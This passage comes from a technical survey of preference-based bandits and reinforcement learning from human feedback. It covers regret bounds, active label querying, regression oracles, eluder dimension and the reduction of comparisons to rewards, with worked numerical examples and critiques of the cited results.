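No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT). To prove this, Saha uses a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary linear bandit problem with numerical rewards. Each time the dueling algorithm proposes two options, the proof plays both and reports the one with the higher noisy reward as the winner. With Gumbel noise, the winners follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a dueling algorithm with lower regret would violate a known lower bound for linear bandits. The same limit applies if the learner proposes more than two options at a time and sees which one wins.

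### Refitting after every label

The maximum likelihood estimate has no closed form in this model, so the learner must refit θ numerically to all past labels in every round. According to Li and colleagues, this takes time of order t log t in round t and T² log T in total, and requires storing every comparison.

Their alternative, a form of online mirror descent, uses each label once and then discards it. The learner keeps only the current weights and a matrix H that summarises the past duels. Let o be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The update is

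θ ← θ − s · H⁻¹ · (σ(θ · z) − o) · z,

with a fixed step size s, followed by a projection back onto the allowed weights. A surprising label moves the weights further than an expected one, and H⁻¹ makes the movement larger in directions with little data. The time for this step depends on the number of features but doesn't grow with the number of labels.

Unlike V, H weights each duel by the slope of the link at the predicted reward difference. A duel between a very good and a very bad response adds little to H, since its outcome was nearly certain beforehand. The weighting gives a tighter ellipsoid. Using Saha's rule for choosing pairs, Li and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√(κT) instead of κd√T. If rewards differ by up to 5, κ is about 150 and the new bound is about 12 times smaller.

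Even √κ may be avoidable. A learner that has nearly converged mostly compares good responses with one another, where the slope is close to its maximum of ¼. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) use this to bound regret for a fixed set of options without contexts. Their algorithm, GINOP, proposes the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about their difference. The main term of the bound grows as √T and depends on the slope at the best option, while κ affects only a lower-order term. When Li and colleagues argued that √κ was necessary for error measured in rewards, they were discussing the quality of a final policy after pure exploration, in which the learner deliberately seeks out uncertain pairs.

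Li and colleagues tested the update on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with labelled pairs of responses, using 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method trained a reward model on 6,400 comparisons, chosen at random or by largest uncertainty.

| Method | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | random | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
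| Maximum likelihood | most uncertain | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| One-pass update | random | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| One-pass update | most uncertain | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

The threefold saving in time is clear, but the differences in accuracy are small, given that results varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points across five runs. For this test, Li and colleagues also approximated the products with H, because the full matrix would have 4,096² entries.

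### Asking for labels only when uncertain

Labels usually cost more than computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) lets the learner propose a pair without requesting a label. Its algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), draws one response at random as a baseline and selects the response with the highest optimistic reward relative to that baseline. If u for this pair is below a threshold Γ, the learner proposes the pair and requests no label. Otherwise, it replaces the baseline with a response drawn from its current policy, requests a label and updates the policy.

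The guarantee depends on the gap Δ, the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any worse one, over all prompts. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, ignoring κ and logarithmic factors. At that level of uncertainty the estimation error is smaller than the gap, so a response that looks best really is best, and rounds without a label add no regret. The number of rounds with u above Γ is at most about d/Γ², by the same determinant argument as before. This gives

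- at most about d²/Δ² labels
- regret of at most about d²/Δ.

Neither grows with T. However, regret here counts only the first response. The baseline is a random response, often a bad one, so a user who has to read both would be poorly served. The learner also needs to know Δ, or try several values. The bound is of little use when Δ is small. For 4,096 features and a gap of 0.1, d²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion labels. A language model can write many responses of almost equal quality, so the gap could well be much smaller than 0.1.

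For language models, Ji and colleagues use a different procedure, ADPO, which their theory does not cover. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), where the model's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. If the implied rewards of two responses differ by less than a threshold, ADPO requests a human label. If they differ by more, it trains on the label the model predicts.

They started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 62,000 labelled pairs, and scored the results on six public benchmarks. ADPO gained most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

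| Training | Human labels | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

ADPO had a higher average than full DPO with about half the labels, but this is weaker evidence for selective querying than it seems. Ordinary DPO also did almost as well when it stopped after 35,700 labels. All of ADPO's advantage comes from TruthfulQA, and it did slightly worse on the other five benchmarks together. When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs instead of training on predicted labels for them, the average fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 human labels. The gain therefore seems to come more from the predicted labels than from the choice of which pairs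 to label.

ADPO also measures something other than u, because a small difference in implied reward may mean either that the model has too little data or that the two responses are about equally good. In the second case more labels won't help, but ADPO keeps requesting them. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, ADPO trains on the wrong label.

### Neural networks

The linear guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces this sum with a neural network, which the learner retrains every round on all the labels collected so far. The learner first picks the option with the highest estimated reward. It then picks the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty about how its reward differs from the first option's. In a Thompson sampling version, the learner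 draws random rewards around the network's estimates instead of adding the bonus.

The formula for the uncertainty u is the same, but the features are different. The features of an option are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters, taken before training begins. If the network is wide enough, training changes each parameter so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model in these features. The proof is then much the same as in the linear case, with d replaced by an effective dimension d̃, which measures how many directions the features of all possible pairs span. The regret is of order κd̃√T, so it grows more slowly than T only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

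The required width is far greater than that of any real network. One term in the error bound is proportional to t^(4/3)/m^(1/6), where m is the width, and the proof requires this term to be of order 1/T. The width must therefore be about T^14, or 10^42 for a thousand rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Networks of ordinary size also change their internal features during training, which the linear approximation rules out. Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic problems, and the results support it as a heuristic, but the theorem doesn't explain its performance there.

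### Regression oracles

Another approach leaves the function class open and assumes that some method exists for fitting it. Theorists call such a method an oracle: a subroutine that the algorithm uses as a black box, with an assumed limit on its error. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, distinguish two kinds for bandits with numerical rewards:

- An online regression oracle receives examples one at a time and predicts each outcome before seeing it. Its total squared error may exceed that of the best function in the class only by a limited amount.
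- An offline regression oracle receives a batch of independent examples from one distribution and returns a single function with a small average error on that distribution.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses an online oracle to predict preferences directly, without a reward. Each function in its class maps a context to a whole preference matrix, which may contain cycles. The main assumption is realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to the class.

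They measure regret against an opponent who knows the true matrix and the learner's probabilities and picks the best reply each round. A learner that draws both options from the von Neumann winner has zero regret. Up to a lower-order term, this measure is at least as strict as Dudík and colleagues' comparison with a fixed policy.

The algorithm, MinMaxDB, works with margins Y(i, j) = 2P(i beats j) − 1, which run from −1 to 1. In each round:

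1. The learner sees the context and asks the oracle to predict the margin for every pair of the K options.
2. It finds probabilities p such that, for every option i, Σ_j Y(i, j) p_j + 2/(γp_i) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. It draws two options independently from p and receives a label.
4. It passes the label to the oracle.

The condition in step 2 controls both exploitation and exploration. The first term is the margin by which i is predicted to beat the learner's mixture, so no option may be predicted to beat the mixture by more than 5K/γ. The second term keeps p_i from getting too small. If i is predicted to lose to the mixture by a margin g, the condition requires p_i ≥ 2/(5K + γg). With ten options and γ = 1,000, an option predicted to tie with the mixture must have a probability of at least 4 percent, while one predicted to win only a quarter of its duels against the mixture needs only about 0.4 percent.

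Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that such probabilities always exist and that the expected regret in a round is then at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error of the oracle's prediction. If the oracle's total excess error over T rounds is at most E, the total regret is at most 5KT/γ + γE/4. Choosing the best γ reduces this bound to √(5KTE). E is of order log |F| for a finite class F of functions, and of order d log(T/d) for linear functions of d features. Regret therefore grows at most as √T in both cases, up to a logarithmic factor for linear functions.

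This solved a problem that Dudík and colleagues had left open, since each of their algorithms was either slow or had more regret than necessary. The solution depends on realizability. Without it, the standard proofs for ordinary bandits require accurate regret estimates for every policy, and Saha and Krishnamurthy show that obtaining these from duels would cause large regret. The bound also grows with K, and the learner needs a prediction for every pair of actions, so a language model would first have to draw a short list of candidate responses. The guarantee would cover only the choice within that list.

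Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, replace the online oracle with an offline one because, they argue, online oracles are computationally infeasible for complex function classes. They report regret of order K√T for K options and √(dT) for continuous sets of options, up to logarithmic factors.

Of the two kinds of oracle, developers can come closer to running the offline one on a large model, because training a reward model on a batch of comparisons is offline regression with a different loss. No theorem shows that a large network trained this way has a small error, but developers can estimate the error on held-out comparisons. They can also update a large network after every label, as an online oracle would, but the known error bounds cover simpler function classes. For instance, with gradient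 descent on linear functions, E is of order √T, and the regret of MinMaxDB grows as T^(3/4).

Offline oracles need not run often either. For ordinary bandits, Qin and Zhang give an algorithm that calls the oracle only about log T times, because it refits the function only at the start of each epoch. The algorithm assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Users' prompts may not satisfy this assumption, since what people ask changes with the news and with what they learn about the model.

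## Large state spaces: confidence sets over general function classes

The algorithms for finite state spaces estimate transitions by counting visits, so their regret grows with the number of states. Counting fails for a robot that sees the world through a camera, because it almost never sees the same image twice. The robot needs one function class for people's preferences and another for transitions, so it can generalise from the trajectories it has seen. The guarantees then depend on two measures of these classes rather than on the number of states.

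### Covering number and eluder dimension

The ε-covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on all inputs. For example, a class might consist of weighted sums of ten features, with all features and weights between 0 and 1. Rounding each weight to two decimals changes the sum by at most 0.05 and leaves 101^10 different functions, so the 0.05-covering number is at most about 10^20. Regret bounds contain only the logarithm of this number, about 46, because the chance that a wrong function fits the labels better than the true one shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. The logarithm is about d log(1/ε) for d weights and about N log(1/ε) for a table with N entries.

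A learner may need many trials to explore a function class even when the logarithm of its covering number is small. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations, and each candidate function is 1 for one combination and 0 for all others. The natural logarithm of the number of candidates is about 14, but the learner may have to try nearly all the combinations.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, accounts for this difficulty. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if the class contains two functions f and g such that

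Σ_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ≤ ε², but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

The two functions have nearly the same values on every input the learner has seen but differ at x, so the learner can still be wrong about the value at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which each input is independent of those before it, at some common scale of at least ε. For the safe, the eluder dimension is about a million.

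In a table whose entries can take any values, the eluder dimension is the number of entries. Each entry counts toward the dimension once, because the other entries give no information about it, but not a second time, because if f and g differ by more than ε at that entry, the first visit already adds more than ε² to the sum. The preference matrix of a hundred options has 4,950 free entries, one for each pair, so its eluder dimension is 4,950.

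For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is roughly d. For example, suppose d = 2 and the learner has seen the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the weights of f and g differ by (a, b), the sum of their squared differences on these inputs is a² + b², which must be at most ε². The two functions then differ by at most ε at every input of length 1 or less, so no such input can extend the sequence. The sequence can be somewhat longer if it starts with short inputs. After (0.1, 0), a can still be as large as 10ε, so the functions can still differ by more than ε at (1, 0). *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound of order d log(R/ε), where R is the largest length of the weight vector, and shows that it is tight up to a constant factor.

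### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bound for trajectory preferences with general function classes. Its algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), extends the finite-state algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. The preference functions T(τ, τ′) give the probability that people prefer trajectory τ to τ′, and need not come from a reward. The bound assumes that the learner's class of preference functions contains the true preference function and that its class of transition models contains the true transition probabilities.

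Most algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning with function classes improve a value function by Bellman updates, which set the value of an action in a state to its reward plus the expected value of the next state. As in finite state spaces, the learner cannot apply these updates directly when rewards are hidden. Chen and colleagues add that preferences may depend on the whole history. The current state alone then has no well-defined value, as with the robot that must visit the pick-up point before the drop-off point.

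PbOP therefore compares whole policies. In each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It fits a preference function to all past labels by least squares, and a transition model to all past moves.
2. It forms two confidence sets. The first contains every preference function whose squared differences from the fitted one, summed over the past pairs of trajectories, are at most β. The second contains the transition models that satisfy a similar condition.
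3. It computes a bonus for each pair of trajectories, equal to the width of the first set, which is the largest disagreement between any two of its functions about that pair. It also computes a bonus for each state–action pair from the second set, and adds these up along each trajectory.
4. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy stays if, against each rival, its estimated probability of winning plus the expected bonuses is at least one half.
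5. It runs the two kept policies with the largest expected bonuses and receives a label.

To fit the transition model in step 1, the learner picks a function V that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and fits the expected value of V in the next state. For example, if V is 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, that expected value is the probability that the robot ends up in the corridor. An algorithm for ordinary rewards can use its current value function as V. PbOP has no value function, so for each state and action it uses the V whose expected value varies most across the transition models in the confidence set.

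Step 4 is impractical even for small problems because the learner has to consider policies that depend on the whole history. With six states, two actions, ten steps and a fixed starting state, there are about 2^(5.6 billion) deterministic policies of this kind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues note that this is true even for finite state spaces. The analysis of PbOP therefore establishes how much data is enough without giving a practical way to find a good policy.

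### Why the regret grows as √K

With high probability, the best policy is among those kept. When it is, an episode's regret is at most a constant times the bonuses of the chosen pair, by the same argument as for Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm. The remaining step is to show that the bonuses can't stay large.

Let d be the eluder dimension of the preference class, and suppose the width for a new pair of trajectories exceeds ε. Then two functions in the confidence set differ by more than ε on this pair. Both are close to the fitted function, so their squared differences on all earlier pairs sum to at most 4β. But their squared differences sum to more than ε² on any group of earlier pairs that the new pair is dependent on, so there are fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups of this kind.

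We can sort all pairs with a width above ε into 4β/ε² + 1 groups by adding each new pair to a group from which it is independent. Such a group always exists, and no group can have more than d members, so at most d(4β/ε² + 1) pairs can have a width above ε. The n-th largest width is therefore at most about √(4dβ/n), and the widths over K episodes add up to at most about 4√(dβK).

The radius β is proportional to the logarithm of the covering number. The argument for transitions is the same, except that K episodes contain about KH transitions instead of K labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is therefore at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

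√(d_P · H · K · log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_T · K · log(N_T/δ)),

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes at scale 1/K, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers. Regret here is the sum of the two policies' shortfalls instead of their average.

In the linear case, the preference probability is a weighted sum of d_T known features of the two trajectories. The transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P known functions, as when the robot has several simulators of a slippery floor and has to learn in what proportions to mix them. The eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are then both about the number of weights, so the regret is of order

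d_P√(HK) + d_T√K.

The number of states appears in this bound only if the function class depends on it. A transition table has a parameter for each combination of state, action and next state, so for tables the bound grows with the square of the number of states, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues' bound grows linearly.

The linear bound also lacks the factor κ, the inverse of the link's smallest slope. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the assumption that preferences are linear. For a logistic link, Chen and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension is larger by a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. If the rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to 5, r is about 38 and r² about 1,400. Li, Foster and colleagues note that it is unknown whether a factor of this size is necessary.

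### The lower bound and the gap of √H

Chen and colleagues obtain their lower bound from a related problem called once-per-episode feedback. In this problem, the learner runs one policy per episode and is told only whether the trajectory succeeded. An algorithm for preferences can solve it as follows:

1. The algorithm proposes two policies, and the learner runs each for one episode.
2. If only one trajectory succeeded, the learner reports it as the winner.
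3. If both succeeded or both failed, the learner flips a coin.

If the trajectories succeed with probabilities p and q, the first wins with probability ½ + (p − q)/2. For 0.8 and 0.4, this is 0.7. The preferences are therefore linear whenever the success probabilities are, and a policy's preference shortfall is half its shortfall in success probability. A preference algorithm with very low regret would also have very low regret with once-per-episode feedback. Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm using once-per-episode feedback has regret of at least order d_P√K + d_T√K on some linear problem, so the same lower bound holds for preference feedback. They also show that PbOP needs only small changes to handle once-per-episode feedback, and that its regret bound then has the same form.

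The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps, in the transition term. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is too large and that a finer analysis using the variance of the outcomes could lower it.

Researchers have removed this factor for ordinary rewards. *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2022) did so with an efficient algorithm for the same linear transition model. *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) allows rewards to change adversarially and gives a bound of order d√K + d², up to logarithmic factors, one of which involves the number of states. Both use value functions, so their methods don't transfer directly to PbOP.

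For preferences, the gap still seems to be open. In March 2026, Shi and colleagues gave a bound for general function classes with the same √H in its transition term, and they leave tightening that term to future work. Their lower bound also includes √H, but they prove it in detail only for one-step episodes and refer to known constructions for longer ones. They also let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, which gives the learner more to estimate. Chen and colleagues assume the same probabilities at every step, so this lower bound would not settle their conjecture.

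### Comparing more than two trajectories

In robotics, a new trajectory can be much harder to obtain than a label. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that runs n policies per episode and receives a label for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of trajectories. Their algorithm, PbOP+, chooses from the policies it has kept the n whose pairs have the largest total bonus. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term of its regret bound is smaller by a factor of about √n. The transition term does not shrink, because extra labels provide no information about transitions.

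The gain comes entirely from the extra labels. Comparing ten trajectories in separate pairs gives 5 labels, whereas comparing every possible pair gives 45. If labels are the main expense, as they often are with language models, comparing all pairs has no advantage in this bound.

An annotator may find it easier to rank n options than to judge every pair, but Chen and colleagues leave rankings as an open problem. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that earlier guarantees for rankings did not improve as the rankings grew longer, and some became worse. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. With d features and T rankings of n options each, their bound on the final policy's shortfall is of order d/√(nT). With the same number of rankings, ranking eight options at a time instead of two would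 halve this bound.

### Whether a best policy exists

Chen and colleagues measure regret against a policy π⋆ that beats or ties every other policy, and they assume that such a policy exists. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption always holds because π⋆ may be randomised. By the minimax argument, some mixture of policies beats or ties every policy, at least if states and actions are finite. A single policy that chooses its actions at random, depending on the history, can produce the same distribution of trajectories as this mixture. PbOP therefore works without a Condorcet winner, and π⋆ is a von Neumann winner.

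As a result, low regret by this measure does not by itself show that a learner has found a von Neumann winner. In the earlier example of a preference cycle, the von Neumann winner wins exactly half of its duels against each of A, B and C. A learner that always proposes A therefore has zero regret, even though C beats A seven times out of ten. PbOP would drop A once it had enough data on how often C beats A, because step 4 compares a policy with every rival.

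### Neural networks

Some function classes with a small eluder dimension are far from linear. Li, Foster and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of certain yes-or-no features are present. With 100 features, the eluder dimension of this class is at most 100. Writing the same functions as weighted sums passed through an increasing function would take at least 2^50 − 1 features, or about 10^15. A guarantee based on the eluder dimension can therefore cover problems that the linear theory cannot handle.

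The eluder dimension of neural networks can be enormous. Li, Foster and colleagues consider a single neuron with d inputs, which computes max(0, θ·x + b), where θ and b together have length at most R. They prove that its eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2).

For R = 2, the proof starts from a large set of directions, no two of which are too close together. For each direction u, the neuron max(0, u·x − (1 − ε)) outputs ε at u and zero at all the others, so testing the others reveals nothing about u. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, there are about 10^35 such directions. PbOP's regret bound then exceeds the number of episodes for any realistic K, so it guarantees nothing.

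Even if the true reward is smoother than this, an optimistic learner may keep testing narrow peaks that don't exist, because the confidence set contains every function that the data have not ruled out. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proved the same lower bound. It also shows that optimism can be inefficient for nonlinear functions and that finding the best option can be very hard for any algorithm. The paper therefore gives an algorithm for finding a local maximum, an option that no small change improves. The algorithm alternates between maximising the return that the current model predicts and updating the model, which works if the model predicts the slope and curvature of the return well enough. However, the guarantee is for ordinary rewards, and a local maximum may be much worse than the best option.

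A different measure of complexity does not necessarily help. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) defines one that is never larger than the eluder dimension, but for functions of this kind it also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Theorists still often assume a finite eluder dimension. *OPRIDE* (2026), for example, assumes this for differences in total reward between two trajectories.

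### Value functions with hidden rewards

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eluder dimension with coverability, which depends on the transitions and the policies but not on the reward class. Coverability is the smallest number C for which, at each step, a single distribution over state–action pairs gives every pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. With S states and A actions, C is at most SA, because the uniform distribution gives every pair probability 1/(SA). It can be much smaller if many states are rare under all policies.

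Their algorithm also uses value functions, even though the rewards are hidden. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards, and pairs each candidate value function with a candidate reward function that supplies the missing rewards. The learner looks for a pair that satisfies the Bellman equation, fits the labels and gives the starting state a high value relative to a fixed reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's value removes the constant that comparisons can't determine.

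For each step h, the learner then follows the resulting policy for h steps and the reference policy for the rest of the episode. An annotator compares this trajectory with one from the reference policy alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with total rewards between 0 and 1, about C · H³ · log N/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where N is the covering number of the function classes. The bound assumes that these classes contain the true functions and that another class contains the results of all Bellman updates.

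The learner must fit the reward and value functions together. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that fits a reward model first and then plans optimistically can get stuck collecting no useful data, however long it runs. But the joint search is computationally hard. Coverability does not make the neuron problem easy either, because if each of 10^35 directions is a separate action that some policy always takes, C is also 10^35.

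Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, use random draws instead of optimism. Their learner needs no separate class of reward functions, because each candidate value function implies a reward for every step, namely the value of the action minus the expected value of the next state. Adding up these rewards along two trajectories and applying the link function gives the probability of a label. Each round has four steps:

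1. The learner draws a value function from its current beliefs.
2. It runs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state.
3. It runs the previous round's policy as the opponent.
4. It receives a label and updates its beliefs.

Their regret bound after T rounds is of order H√(dTβ), where d is the Bellman eluder dimension. The factor β is proportional to κ² and to the logarithm of a quantity similar to the covering number. The Bellman error of a value function is the amount by which it violates the Bellman equation at a given state and action. The Bellman eluder dimension is the eluder dimension of the class of these errors, with distributions over state–action pairs in place of single inputs. For linear value functions, it is roughly the number of features.

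The result is weaker than it looks. Feng and Fu set κ to 2 for the logistic link, but the inverse slope is at least 4 and far larger when rewards can differ a lot. The main analysis assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, which it needs to compute the implied rewards. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them by counting visits, but this fails in a large state space. They also have to enlarge the function class to contain everything the learner might come to believe. For a finite class, they concede that this may make the regret bound linear in T. Sampling from the learner's beliefs is also computationally difficult for a general class.

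The proof also has a gap. It bounds the Bellman error at each step separately, using a result for labels that depend only on that step, but the actual labels depend on the total over all steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct two-step problems, with known transitions and a small Bellman eluder dimension, where this difference matters. A learner that sees the reward of each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of reward parameters, but one that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d. Comparisons give even less information than totals, so Feng and Fu's bound can hold in general only if their additional assumptions exclude such problems.

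## Reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning and randomised exploration

Many preference-based algorithms for problems with states require a search through policies or function classes for which no efficient method is known, while ordinary reinforcement learning has efficient algorithms for many of the same problems. Given this gap, Wang and colleagues argue that preference feedback mostly does not need its own algorithms, because a simple interface can turn comparisons into rewards for an existing algorithm, much as Ailon and colleagues reused ordinary bandit algorithms for duels.

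### The preference-to-reward interface

The interface sits between an ordinary learning algorithm and the annotators. It stores a set of plausible reward functions, which at first is the whole function class, and a fixed trajectory τ₀ from a policy that acts at random. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
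2. Otherwise, it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every plausible reward function r. If these values differ by less than 2ε₀, it returns one of them without asking anyone.
3. If they differ by more, annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface applies the inverse of the link function to the share of comparisons that τ won, and returns the result.
4. After such comparisons, it discards every reward function whose squared errors on the labels from step 3 add up to more than ε₀²/4.

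All labels are rewards relative to τ₀. This shifts every trajectory's reward by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward is an unknown weight times the number of parcels it delivers, plus another unknown weight times the number of walls it scrapes. In τ₀ it delivers one parcel and scrapes nothing. The algorithm first requests the reward of a trajectory with two parcels. The plausible reward functions differ widely on this trajectory, so annotators compare it with τ₀. The two-parcel trajectory wins 73 percent of the time, which gives it a label of about 1. A trajectory with three parcels then gets the label 2 without any comparison, because the weight on parcels is about 1 in all remaining functions. A trajectory with one parcel and one scrape needs new comparisons. If it wins 27 percent of them, its label is −1, and the interface can label any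 later mixture of parcels and scrapes without further comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the link is known and that the function class contains the true reward. Let d_R be the eluder dimension of this class, with constants added to its functions, and let α be the smallest slope of the link over the possible reward differences. (This is 1/κ in the earlier notation.) The ordinary algorithm must also tolerate small errors. Suppose it finds a policy within ε of the best from C episodes with probability 1 − δ, even if every label is off by up to g. With the interface, it then does the same from C episodes of preference feedback with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number of comparisons is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

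d_R² / (α²g²).

For finite state spaces, Wang and colleagues use an existing algorithm, UCBVI-BF. It tolerates errors of order ε/H in each step's reward, since these add up to at most order ε over the H steps of an episode. The eluder dimension is about SA, the number of state–action pairs. The learner therefore needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, and its running time is polynomial.

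This result uses an easier kind of feedback than most of the theory for problems with states. UCBVI-BF needs a reward for every step, so the annotators compare single state–action pairs. If they can judge only whole trajectories, the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm must learn from one number per episode. For that case, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that searches for the most favourable combination of policy, rewards and transitions. This search is again difficult, and the interface doesn't make it faster.

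### Why the comparisons do not grow with the episodes

Annotators judge a trajectory only if two plausible functions differ on it by at least 2ε₀. At least one of the two must then be wrong by ε₀ or more, even though it fits all the earlier labels. The new trajectory is therefore independent, in the eluder-dimension sense, of those already judged, and this can happen at most d_R times. After that, the interface can label further episodes without annotators.

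Each of these d_R labels must be accurate to about ε₀/√d_R, or their combined error could make the interface discard the true reward function. The average of m comparisons has an error of about 1/√m, and inverting the link multiplies this by up to 1/α. So m must be about d_R/(α²ε₀²) for each of the d_R trajectories, which gives the theorem's bound.

Two simpler methods lack this property. In the first, annotators judge every trajectory the algorithm produces, so their work grows with the number of episodes and training has to pause for each answer. In the second, the learner fits a complete reward function before it starts reinforcement learning. Without a good existing dataset, it must first collect trajectories from every relevant part of the state space, which Wang and colleagues consider at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. With the interface, the ordinary reinforcement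 learning algorithm already does this exploration.

The number of comparisons can still be very large. In the robot example, with two weights, reward differences of at most 2, ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for m gives about 67,000 comparisons for each judged trajectory, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that these comparisons are independent, but an annotator who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the first answer. Rankings have a similar problem. In the Plackett–Luce model, ranking many copies of two trajectories yields many independent comparisons at once, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently.

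Some of the comparisons are needed only because the reduction treats the ordinary algorithm as a black box. For whole trajectories, the number of comparisons the interface needs grows as d_R³. Wang and colleagues also modify the algorithm to fit rewards directly to the preference labels, which reduces this growth from cubic to linear in d_R. However, the modified algorithm needs a label in every episode, so the number of comparisons also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

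### Rewards that comparisons cannot identify

The interface requires a link function that is known and not flat. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy may be impossible to identify if either condition fails. Their example for an unknown link has three outcomes.

Suppose an episode can end well, moderately or badly. People prefer the good outcome to the moderate one 70 percent of the time, the moderate to the bad one 80 percent of the time, and the good to the bad one 90.3 percent of the time. Two sets of rewards explain these numbers equally well:

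| Outcome | Reward if the link is logistic | Reward under the other link |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | −1.386 | −0.3 |

The other link rises with slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 after that. Suppose a safe action always leads to the moderate outcome, while a risky one leads to the good outcome with probability 0.61 and to the bad one otherwise. The risky action is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on which link is correct. (The published proof mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, which would make the safe action better in both cases.) Assuming the wrong link loses little reward here, because the two sets of rewards give different best actions only if the probability of the good outcome is between 0.600 and 0.621.

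A flat link can cause larger losses, as in the earlier example where the labels don't show whether a risky policy's prize is worth 10 or 2.

Both examples depend on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the learner only needs to know which trajectory is best, so the order of the outcomes is enough. If they are random, it also needs to know how far apart the rewards are. The batch comparisons proposed by Zhang and colleagues can supply this information because annotators have to weigh good outcomes against bad ones.

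Even a known link with a positive slope may be too flat in practice. For the logistic link, α shrinks exponentially with the largest reward difference, and the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/α². This factor is about 23,000 for differences of up to 5 and 485 million for differences of up to 10. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace α and reduce the number of comparisons, which also matters when the policy is a language model. Their conclusion that preference feedback "may not be more difficult" than reward feedback therefore applies mainly when reward differences are moderate. For preferences that no reward explains, they instead reduce the problem to a game between two learners.

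### Making both policies good

The interface's guarantee covers only the final policy. During learning, one of the two trajectories in every comparison is τ₀, which came from random actions and may be poor. This doesn't matter in a laboratory, but it does if users have to experience the results of both trajectories.

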